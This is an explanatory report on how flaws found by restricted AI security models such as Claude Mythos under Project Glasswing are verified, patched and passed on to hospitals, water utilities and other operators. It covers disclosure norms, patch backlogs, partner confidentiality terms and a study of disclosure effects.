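# How defensive findings from restricted AI models should spread across critical infrastructure

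## How a discovered flaw becomes protection for a hospital or water utility

Hospitals, water utilities, power companies and banks run on software that other people write, and that software contains flaws. Few specialists could find these flaws, and the work was slow. AI models now find thousands of them. Attackers can use this ability as well as defenders, so since April 2026 AI developers have released some of the models best at finding flaws only to organisations they have vetted. Under this restricted access, the developer decides who may use a model, or its cyber capabilities. One such programme, Project Glasswing, had about 50 partners in its first weeks, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

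Most operators, meaning organisations that run an essential service, have had no access to restricted AI models. They can still benefit from defensive findings, which are anything that organisations with access learn from using a restricted model that helps protect systems. A finding does not protect anyone immediately. A flaw in the software of a water pump's controller, for example, remains until somebody changes something at the pump station, and many people have to act before that happens.

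### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. The resulting harm ranges from access to someone's private data to physical damage and bodily injury, according to *Vulnerability*, a reference page from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is the code or technique that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, and it protects operators only after they install it.

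A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the vendor has issued a fix. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts zero-days by this definition. Journalists often use the term more loosely for any flaw that becomes public before a patch exists, whether or not attackers have exploited it.

Each publicly disclosed vulnerability normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2024-57727, so that a vendor, a hospital and a security firm know they are discussing the same flaw. Many also get a severity rating from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In its current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, warns that the score "is not a measure of risk". A critical flaw on a machine with no outside connection may matter less to a utility than a medium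 one in the software its engineers use to log in from home.

Coordinated disclosure means telling a product's maker about a flaw first, and the public after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period in between, when only chosen parties know, is the embargo. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the fix comes sooner, the team publishes the details 30 days after it. Anthropic describes the industry's convention as disclosure 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes early.

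Much of what operators need to protect is operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. NIST's *operational technology* (2016), a glossary entry from the US standards agency, also includes building automation and physical access control. Information technology, by contrast, handles data. An office can usually restart a mail server at night, but it is harder for a utility to restart the controller that doses a town's drinking water.

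### Kinds of finding, and who can use them

Knowledge of a specific flaw is useful mainly to the vendor, who can change the code. A hospital that learns only that its scanner's software has a flaw can do little about it, while an attacker can use the same information as a starting point for an attack. That is why people guard this kind of finding most closely.

A patch is useful to every operator that runs the product, and operators can apply it with little understanding of the flaw. They do need someone authorized to change the machine and a time when the machine can stop. A workaround, also called a mitigation, leaves the flaw in place but blocks the way to it, for example by closing a network port, switching off a feature, or taking a device off the internet. Operators can apply one before a patch exists, and it may be the only fix they ever get for old equipment whose maker has stopped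 issuing patches. Workarounds usually make the system less convenient to use.

A detection rule describes the traces that an attack leaves in network traffic or computer logs, so that monitoring software can raise an alarm. The rule does not stop the attack by itself, and it does not help an operator that keeps no logs or has nobody to answer an alarm at night. A bank with its own security team can use a rule within hours, but a small utility would realistically need an outside firm to monitor its network and use the rule on its behalf.

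Sharing tools and working methods could in principle help the most, since one good method can find many flaws. Anthropic has offered qualifying customers the instructions and scanning software that its partners developed. To benefit from these, an organization needs source code to scan and engineers to act on the results. Vendors and some large operators have both, but few rural hospitals have either. Such a hospital can instead follow the simpler advice that Anthropic repeats from national security agencies, which is to harden default settings, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep full logs. Those measures help even when a patch arrives late.

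### From discovery to installation

CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides coordinated disclosure into six phases and names five roles: the finder, the reporter who tells the vendor, the vendor, the coordinator who mediates, and the deployer who installs the remedy. The path is easier to follow here in seven steps, because findings from AI models are often checked before they are reported, and deployers miss news of a patch for different reasons than they fail to install it. The steps are: find, verify, report, write the patch, publish, learn of the patch, and install it.

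The person who finds the flaw may be an independent researcher, a vendor's employee or an engineer running an AI model. This step fails when nobody with the right skills examines a product, which is likely for specialised equipment with few users.

A model's output is at first only a hypothesis, so somebody must next reproduce the flaw to verify it and judge how serious it is. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws that its models had found in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic prioritizes serious-looking cases for review, so that percentage may not hold for the rest. Anthropic names human review as the step that limits the pace, and false alarms are plainly not the cause of the backlog.

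The reporter then tells the vendor or, for open-source code, the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, more than 3,000 of them directly and without the outside check, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635. A coordinator can help when a report stalls because the vendor has no address for receiving reports or does not answer. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026) describes how a team at Idaho National Laboratory does this work for CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An analyst opens a case, connects the researcher with the vendor, and helps them reconcile the vendor's development cycle with the researcher's deadline. If one side stops cooperating, a laboratory can check the patch or workaround instead. If no patch is possible, the team publishes mitigations with the disclosure.

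The vendor or maintainer has to write the patch. Of the 5,087 flaws reported, Anthropic knew of 629 with a released fix, about 12%. The share is low partly because maintainers had only just received some of the reports, and partly because they were overloaded. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The dashboard covers only open-source software, and commercial vendors with paid staff may do better.

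A component that many products share adds another round of work. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (December 2026) reported a flaw in CODESYS, software used in many manufacturers' industrial controllers. The flaw affected 26 products, and fixes were available for 13 of them.

Publishing a flaw helps operators fix it but can also help attackers find it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with American, Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, recommends that vendors publish an advisory that anyone can read without a login, listing the affected versions, the remedies and any signs of attack. Some vendors prefer a silent fix, which removes the flaw without mentioning it, but far fewer customers then install the update because they don't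 know it is urgent.

Publishing flaws before a patch is ready is worse. In November 2026 a researcher released more than 30 flaws in N-central, a product for managing computers remotely. Attacks began shortly afterwards, while the vendor was still rushing to fix the flaws that attackers could exploit without logging in (Arghire, *Hackers Target N-central Zero-Days as N-able Rushes Patches*, 2026).

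Even when a flaw is published in an orderly way, operators have limited time to act before attackers exploit it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reproduces figures showing that the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. The average covers only flaws for which an exploit exists, so it is a poor guide to the typical flaw, but it means operators have less than a day, on average, to respond to the dangerous ones. AI agents may shorten the time further. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that they can build working exploits from public clues about a flaw.

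To learn of a patch, an operator has to see the advisory and recognise that it concerns something it owns. Recognising this is hard when the flaw is in a component inside another company's product. Public databases used to give operators more help with this matching. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would add severity scores and lists of affected products only to CVE records that meet its priority criteria, because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. The remaining records still appear, but without these additions. Sector bodies such as the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) relay notices to their members, and WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) passed on the July guide a day after its release.

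Only the deployer installs the patch. In CERT/CC's table of roles, four of the five can publish an advisory, but only the deployer acts in the final phase. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations with operational technology, in which 15% applied patches monthly or more often. When asked about obstacles, 48% named a shortage of staff or expertise and 47% named fear of downtime. An exploit can appear in 20 hours, so even organisations that patch monthly will often install the patch after the exploit is available.

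### An invented example

Suppose a large bank, a rural hospital and a small water utility all use the same remote-access component, which lets a technician control a computer from elsewhere. The bank has access to a restricted AI model. The model finds that a specially built message lets an outsider bypass the component's login, and the bank's engineers reproduce the attack and report it to the vendor. That afternoon they block outside connections to the component on the bank's network. Two weeks later the vendor releases a patch and an advisory. The bank uses its software inventory to find the component on 400 machines, tests the patch overnight and finishes installing it within three days.

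The flawed component is inside the maintenance software for the hospital's scanner. One of the hospital's two IT staff reads the advisory but moves on, because it names the component, which the hospital never bought separately. The scanner's maker needs seven weeks to build the patch into its product, test it and send out an update. The hospital then waits to install the update until a day when the scanner is free.

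At the water utility, a contractor installed the component years ago so that staff could adjust the pumps remotely. Nobody on the staff knows its name or receives the vendor's notices, and the contractor visits four times a year. If someone the manager would believe had phoned on the first day, before any patch existed, the utility could have protected itself by switching off remote access and sending someone to adjust the pumps in person.

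The vendor did its part well in this story, and two of the three operators stayed exposed for weeks or months. Simple arithmetic shows how ordinary that result is. Suppose, again as an illustration, that vendors fix 80% of the flaws reported to them, that 50% of the operators concerned hear of a given fix, and that 30% of those who hear install it in time. Each share applies only to what survived the step before, so the shares multiply:

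0.80 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.12

Operators receive 12% of the protection that the findings could have given, although none of the three shares looks disastrous on its own. If vendors fixed every flaw, the total would rise only to 15%. It would reach 24% if twice as many operators heard of the fixes, or if twice as many of those who heard installed them in time. As long as only 30% of those who hear install the fixes in time, improving the earlier steps cannot raise the total above 30%.

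The 80% is also generous. Replacing it with the 12% from Anthropic's dashboard brings the product below 2%, though the 12% should grow as maintainers work through their reports. Protection is also likely to be uneven, which an average doesn't show. The operators that hear of fixes are probably those with staff to install them, so the bank may receive nearly all of the protection and the utility almost none.

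The calculation changes when the vendor runs the software itself. CERT/CC points out that a cloud provider can be both vendor and deployer. Its customers don't have to hear about the patch or install it, so in the illustration 80% of the protection reaches them.

### Why the small operators matter to the rest

A rural hospital cannot run for long without water, so the loss of even a utility with a few thousand customers can close an emergency room and send its patients to the next hospital. Small operators also share suppliers with each other, and often with larger operators, so a weakness they have in common can be worth more to an attacker than any one of them.

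A real case from 2025 resembles the invented one. On 12 June, CISA warned in *Ransomware Actors Exploit Unpatched SimpleHelp Remote Monitoring and Management* (2025) that ransomware groups, which disrupt a victim's systems or steal its data and demand payment, had attacked customers of a company that makes billing software for utilities. The groups had used unpatched copies of SimpleHelp, a remote-management tool. CISA had added the flaw to its public list of exploited vulnerabilities four months earlier, on 13 February. The flaw had been found, verified and published, but the last two steps failed, and this exposed organisations that had only bought billing software.

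An intrusion can also start at a client and spread to others. If the contractor in the invented example uses one password for all its clients, an intruder at the smallest utility may find it and get into the rest. A billing company that updates its own copy of SimpleHelp does not fix the copies still running on its customers' machines, so CISA was right to address its advice on the software to vendors, their downstream customers and end users.

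## Who has had access to the restricted models, and what they may pass on

### The launch of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners. Four were large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), three made chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), and two were security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two were JPMorganChase, the only bank, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. None of the eleven was a hospital, water utility or power company. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access because they build or maintain critical software.

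Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, or about $2 million per organisation if shared evenly. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, since volunteers would have to deal with many of the reports.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because, it wrote, the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider, just by connecting, crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system used in many firewalls. In Anthropic's own tests, the model produced a working exploit on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to stop people from using the model for attacks. It also expected other developers to build similar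 models soon, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* noted that some observers thought the caution was partly marketing. The model's ability to carry out attacks seems to have been real. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. That result doesn't settle whether marketing was also a motive, because a company can use a model's real dangers to advertise it.

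At the launch, Anthropic promised to share what it learned "so the whole industry can benefit", and to report publicly within 90 days (by 6 July). It expected less of the partners, who would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic published an update on 22 May with totals and a few examples, and said that much more detail would follow once operators had widely installed the patches. The launch page shows no separate July report, although Anthropic added a note to the page in October.

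### What the partners and Anthropic found

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, disclosed 26 vulnerabilities on 13 May. It normally discloses fewer than five a month.

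Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. It withheld the details because attackers could use them against people who had not yet updated. It also did not say who had rated the flaws as high or critical. When outside reviewers checked open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical, they agreed with that rating in 62% of cases. If the partners' total also relies on the model's ratings and the same share holds, the number of serious flaws is closer to 6,000.

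The public figures for verification and patching come from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, which are separate from the partners' work. The May figures below cover only flaws rated high or critical, and the November figures, from Anthropic's dashboard, cover flaws of every severity.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 (high or critical) | 2 November 2026 (all severities) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
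| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. The two columns cover different severities, so the small fall means little, but there is no sign in the figures that maintainers are catching up with the reports.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company's November total of reported flaws was lower than October's because it stopped counting many reports that described the same bug as another finding, along with some findings it had withdrawn.

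In late August, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found further problems when he compared Anthropic's dashboard with the company's ledger of individual findings. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own vulnerability data, but anyone could repeat the comparison from Anthropic's published records. He considers Anthropic's numbers inconsistent but still thinks AI tools are very valuable for finding flaws.

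Garrity's counts can also be used to estimate the pace of repair. Between late August and 2 November, the number of candidates rose from 26,153 to 37,966, while patches rose from 421 to 629, or about 21 a week. At that pace, maintainers would need about four years to patch the flaws already reported to them, even if Anthropic reported no more. It could take less time, since Anthropic misses some silent fixes and many of the reports are recent.

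The partners have probably patched faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

### The confidentiality terms and the change of May 2026

In the first weeks, partners could not share their findings outside the programme. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, a Reuters report (Babu, 2026), said that partners had asked for confidentiality because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. The spokesperson said that there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement), but that Anthropic had written the protections into the agreements partners signed.

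These terms suited a company that was still fixing its own products. They were much worse for outsiders who used the same software, because a partner could know of a danger to them and have no clear right to warn them. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, argued in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, released on 18 May, that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. American Banker reported that his example was a large organisation with access to Mythos that wants to warn smaller hospitals or utilities running the same systems.

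Anthropic had begun telling partners about new terms the week before. Partners may now generally say that they belong to Glasswing. They may also, at their own discretion, share findings, best practices, tools and code with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators and other government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media, or the public. They don't have to go through Anthropic, which ITPro pointed out could have become a bottleneck.

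Partners must still follow coordinated disclosure norms, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. In practice, they can quite freely share scanning methods and flaws that already have a patch. They must be much more careful with unpatched flaws, although an early warning about one could be the most useful to a hospital.

Banks seem to have benefited first. American Banker wrote that the new terms let JPMorganChase formally share findings with community and regional banks for the first time. Quartz (2026) reported that US banks with access were already sharing findings with such banks. Both accounts can be right if the earlier sharing was informal. Financial regulators were also working on the problem. Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial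 system, at the request of the Bank of England's governor.

### Permission to share, and whether anyone has a duty to

Under the May terms, a partner with permission to share may warn a small utility about a flaw in software they both use, but is not required to. Although the terms removed a contractual obstacle, the partners' original reasons for secrecy may still apply. A company that admits to a serious flaw still risks attracting attackers, and its staff must write the warning and answer the questions that follow.

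None of Anthropic's public documents on the programme requires partners to pass on what they find. The launch text comes closest, but it mentions only partners sharing with each other, as far as they are able. Anthropic itself promised to inform the whole industry, but no partner has to supply the material for this.

Anthropic's disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, does not fill the gap, because it applies to flaws that Anthropic itself discovers in open-source software or in other software it is authorised to study. It does not cover a flaw that a bank finds with Anthropic's model. Even for its own findings, Anthropic describes what it aims to do and reserves the right to change its deadlines.

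The current access rules permit disclosure without requiring it. In its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic lists coordinated disclosure among the work that approved users may do independently, but does not ask them to report what they find to anyone. A duty to report could appear in the full terms, which applicants accept in an online portal, or in the agreements that individual partners signed. If one exists, Anthropic has not mentioned it publicly, which would be odd after the criticism in May.

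Under the guide, members may by default use the model for security work only on their own code, products and infrastructure, and work for customers needs separate approval. A member bank can tell a smaller bank about a flaw in software they both use, but its membership alone does not allow it to offer to scan the smaller bank's systems with the model.

### The expansion of June 2026

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. This would bring the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new group included organisations from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

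Many of the new partners were vendors, some of them nonprofits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any partner's codebase could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company whose software runs in thousands of water utilities could meet that standard, but hardly any single utility could. If places are scarce, choosing the vendor makes sense, because one repair can protect all of its customers. But the customers still have to install the repair, and the model doesn't help them with equipment that the vendor no longer supports.

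Cybersecurity Dive reported that some of the new members run infrastructure themselves. Anthropic named none of them and did not say how many came from each sector, so readers cannot tell whether "water" means twenty utilities or a single maker of pump controllers. A hospital outside the programme that wants to know whether anyone has used the model to check its scanner's software has no list of members to consult and can only ask the scanner's maker.

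Journalists and some members named a few of the participants. Capital Brief, relaying the *Financial Times*, listed NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the login company Okta, and three South Korean firms: Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. ENISA was the first EU agency to get access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Unnamed sources in CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* said the group also included the cloud security company Netskope and the data management company Rubrik. BT became the first British company to join publicly, as Hale reported in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026). The American regional bank Fifth Third received an invitation, according to PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026). None of these organisations is a hospital,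 a water utility or a power company, although the unnamed members may include some.

The three South Korean firms had recently invested in Anthropic, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government*. That doesn't show they bought their places, since two large chipmakers and a telecoms company would fit Anthropic's stated criteria anyway. But it is hard for outsiders to check whether Anthropic applied the criteria evenly, because only Anthropic announced them and it chose not to publish the list.

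### Membership since June

Anthropic has not announced a new total since June. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) reported that the programme was still expanding in collaboration with the US government, focusing on those who protect critically important infrastructure. By then members had also received Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, although a US export-control directive had suspended all access to Mythos 5 for part of June.

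On 6 October Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into the highest of three access levels in its Cyber Verification Program, to which other organisations can also apply. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The group invited in April is now part of a larger system of vetted access, so the last published count of Glasswing members, about 200, leaves out everyone who has since obtained access by applying.

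Anthropic does not think a programme of this size is enough. It wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools. Glasswing's 200 members would be at most about one in a thousand of them, and many of the rest have nobody on staff who could use such a model.

### Four answers

Defensive findings can reach everyone else in four main ways. Vendors and maintainers can fix software at its source, so that protection arrives in ordinary updates. Organisations with access can share findings with sector bodies such as ISACs and with government agencies, which pass them on to operators. AI developers can give many more defenders direct access to the models. Outside specialists can do the work for operators that lack the staff.

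## Fixing software at its source

A rural hospital and a water utility own very different equipment, but their office computers probably run the same operating system, use one of a few browsers, and connect through network devices from a handful of makers. Much of this software also contains the same open-source components. When a browser's maker fixes a flaw and the browser updates itself, the update protects the hospital without help from a sector body, an AI model or security staff, even if nobody there has heard of the flaw.

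Fixing a flaw at its source also means that fewer people know about it before it is patched. A warning to thousands of utilities would probably leak, whereas a vendor's team can work on the flaw privately and publish once the patch is ready. Vendors can also catch flaws before anyone installs the software. By June, many Glasswing partners were using the model to check new code before release, according to Anthropic. At the launch, Anthropic described the partners as responsible for "the infrastructure billions of people depend on", which helps explain why it started with them.

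Attackers also concentrate on widely used products. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that 12% of all vulnerabilities published since January 2024 were in the products of 13 organisations with early access. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.8% of the vulnerabilities in these products within two months of publication, twice the rate for other products.

### What the launch partners disclosed and fixed

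Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used the launch of Project Glasswing to measure the effect of access to Claude Mythos Preview. He collected all 176,384 CVE records published from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 entries that appear only in China's national database. He assigned each vulnerability to the firms whose products it affects, so a flaw that Google's researchers find in an Apple product counts as Apple's.

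The 13 treated firms are the eleven outside launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none could join later and affect the comparison. He also compared the treated firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Intel and five banks, but only up to May 2026, because some may have gained access in the June expansion.

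His method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change at firms with access with the change at firms without it over the same months. For each firm and month from October 2025 to September 2026, he estimated:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of vulnerabilities the firm published that month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always publishing more than Lenovo, and the month effect accounts for changes common to all firms. β measures the extra proportional growth at the firms with access. The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing, which nobody can test directly.

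Mosk estimated β at 0.784, meaning disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 46% to 230%. Thirteen firms is a small sample for this kind of analysis, so he also estimated the effect separately for each firm and tested the average, which was still clearly above zero (p = 0.002).

The additional flaws included serious ones. High-impact vulnerabilities, those whose potential damage is above the median, rose by about 150%, and flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled. Flaws unrelated to memory rose at least as much as memory errors, which AI models are known to be good at finding and which are easy to confirm because they crash the program.

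The firms were probably publishing newly found flaws, not just clearing old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, so the firms' own credited finds account for only about a third of the increase.

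Repairs did not slow down measurably. Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% for 658 flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. The distributors that package Linux for users still took a median of one day to pass on fixes. Both measures leave out flaws that vendors have not yet fixed and disclosed, and a backlog would appear first among those flaws.

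Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers whom vendors had credited in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. This shift could help products that the model has not reached, although part of the 57% drop may come from a decline that began in 2025.

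### How much of the increase came from the model

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison. The table converts Mosk's estimates into percentages.

| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | about +120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms he identified by name | about +90% |
| All Chinese firms, allowing for earlier access to Claude Opus 4.6 | about +63% |
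| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | about +40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretended launch in April 2025 | about −3%, indistinguishable from zero |

The effect remains when any one of the 13 firms is left out, so neither Google nor Microsoft alone can explain it. The method also found no effect for the pretended launch, which is reassuring evidence that it does not find effects everywhere.

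The main weakness of the Chinese comparison is that Chinese firms had no access to Anthropic's public models, as well as Mythos Preview, and relied on domestic models with weaker cyber abilities. Mosk adjusts for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. But Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after the Glasswing launch and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later, so the comparison cannot separate the restricted model's effect from theirs. China's disclosure rules also differ, requiring firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Mosk found no sign that the authorities tightened disclosure around the launch, but he could not observe flaws that never reached a public database.

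The large non-Chinese firms could use the public models, so they are the better test of what restricted access added. The 40% estimate is significant only at the 10% level by the usual test, and it covers only the first two months. This explains some of the gap, since the effect against Chinese firms was also smaller in those months than later. By summer the increase had spread well beyond the launch partners. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from 28 vulnerabilities per month before the launch to 719 per month from June to September. It may have joined in June, but it is not on any public list.

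Published vulnerabilities are also an imperfect measure of repair. Cloudflare is one of the 26 firms that Mosk treats as lacking access, yet by 22 May it had used the model to find 2,000 bugs. His data contain no Cloudflare vulnerabilities for April and May, probably because Cloudflare runs much of its own software and can fix it without a public notice. Its customers may have benefited a great deal from fixes that the data do not show.

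### Whether attackers lost anything

Publishing more flaws could have helped attackers, so Mosk checked two catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities, from CISA and VulnCheck. The share of the 13 firms' vulnerabilities exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to that of Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4%. Zero-days accounted for most of the fall.

However, the number of exploited vulnerabilities stayed at about 6.5 a month across the 13 firms, counting exploitation within three months. Suppose a vendor publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two of them. If the vendor then publishes another 120 that nobody attacks, the exploited share falls from 2% to 0.9%, but its customers face as many attacks as before. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established".

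The evidence has other weaknesses. The one-month fall is not statistically significant when compared with the large non-Chinese firms, although the three-month fall is. Chinese firms had only eight vulnerabilities exploited within three months in the main period, and security firms tend to detect attacks on Chinese products later. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but they are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

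Still, the result is mildly good news. Published exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures, and the added flaws scored as high as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation, yet no wave of attacks followed within three months. If the vendors did remove flaws that attackers would later have found, the number of attacks should eventually fall. Mosk points out that this drop would take time to appear, because most of the exploits attackers used in mid-2026 predated the launch.

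The study provides little direct evidence about hospitals and utilities. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, most of which are huge companies with large security teams and well-practised ways of releasing updates. A pump-controller maker with six engineers might find just as many flaws but fix few of them. Mosk also acknowledges that he does not observe whether users installed the patches. His data would look the same whether a patch reached most users within days, as an automatic browser update would, or sat unused for a year, as a patch for a hospital server might.

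### Whether makers and maintainers can keep up

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across his 13 firms. Some of the difference is harmless, because Glasswing had about 50 partners, some flaws were in software that customers never install, and others were still under embargo. But Mosk thinks a shortage of people to fix flaws may also explain part of it.

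Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, set out why cheap discovery need not produce cheap repair. They divide the cost of each accepted fix into parts:

cost per accepted fix = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N_c × π_s)

C_G is the cost of generating candidate flaws, and C_V is the cost of checking them. C_R is the cost of preparing patches and tests, and C_T is the cost of the maintainers' work of prioritising, reviewing and releasing. N_c is the number of candidates, and π_s is the share of them that are real.

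Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws for $10,000, and expert time costs $100 an hour. Checking all of them at two hours each costs $200,000. Half are real, and each real flaw takes another ten hours to patch, review and release, which adds $500,000. Each fix then costs $1,420, of which the model accounts for $20, so making the model free would barely lower the cost. If a better model raised the share of real flaws to 90%, the cost per fix would fall to about $1,230, but the work of patching, reviewing and releasing fixes would grow from 5,000 hours to 9,000. The extra hours matter more than the lower cost to volunteers who can work only in the evenings.

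Well-staffed vendors can handle much of this work. Mozilla found 271 flaws with Mythos for one version of Firefox and rated 180 of them high severity. In April alone, it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources. Pesoli and colleagues attribute much of this to the system around the model, which ran tests automatically, removed duplicates, tracked each bug, and fed patches into Mozilla's normal releases. Mozilla built this system on testing tools it already had, and most open-source projects have nothing similar.

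Anthropic's figures for open-source projects are less encouraging. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, or 6%. By 2 November, the share with a known patch had risen to 12%, but the number without one had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic says it considers maintainers' existing workload when deciding whom to contact, so the backlog would probably have grown even faster otherwise.

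### AI-written patches, credits and free scans

Anthropic's main reply is that models can also do more of the repair work. Since 21 August, it has let enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which suggests a fix for each flaw. A person must review and approve every patch. The suggested fixes reduce C_R in the cost formula but leave much of C_T, because someone who knows the program still has to judge whether a change breaks something else. That judgment is easier for a company repairing its own code than for a volunteer who receives a stranger's patch.

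The most useful figure would be how often maintainers accept such patches unchanged. The public dashboard doesn't show this, because it counts a flaw as patched when any patch lands after the report, regardless of who wrote it.

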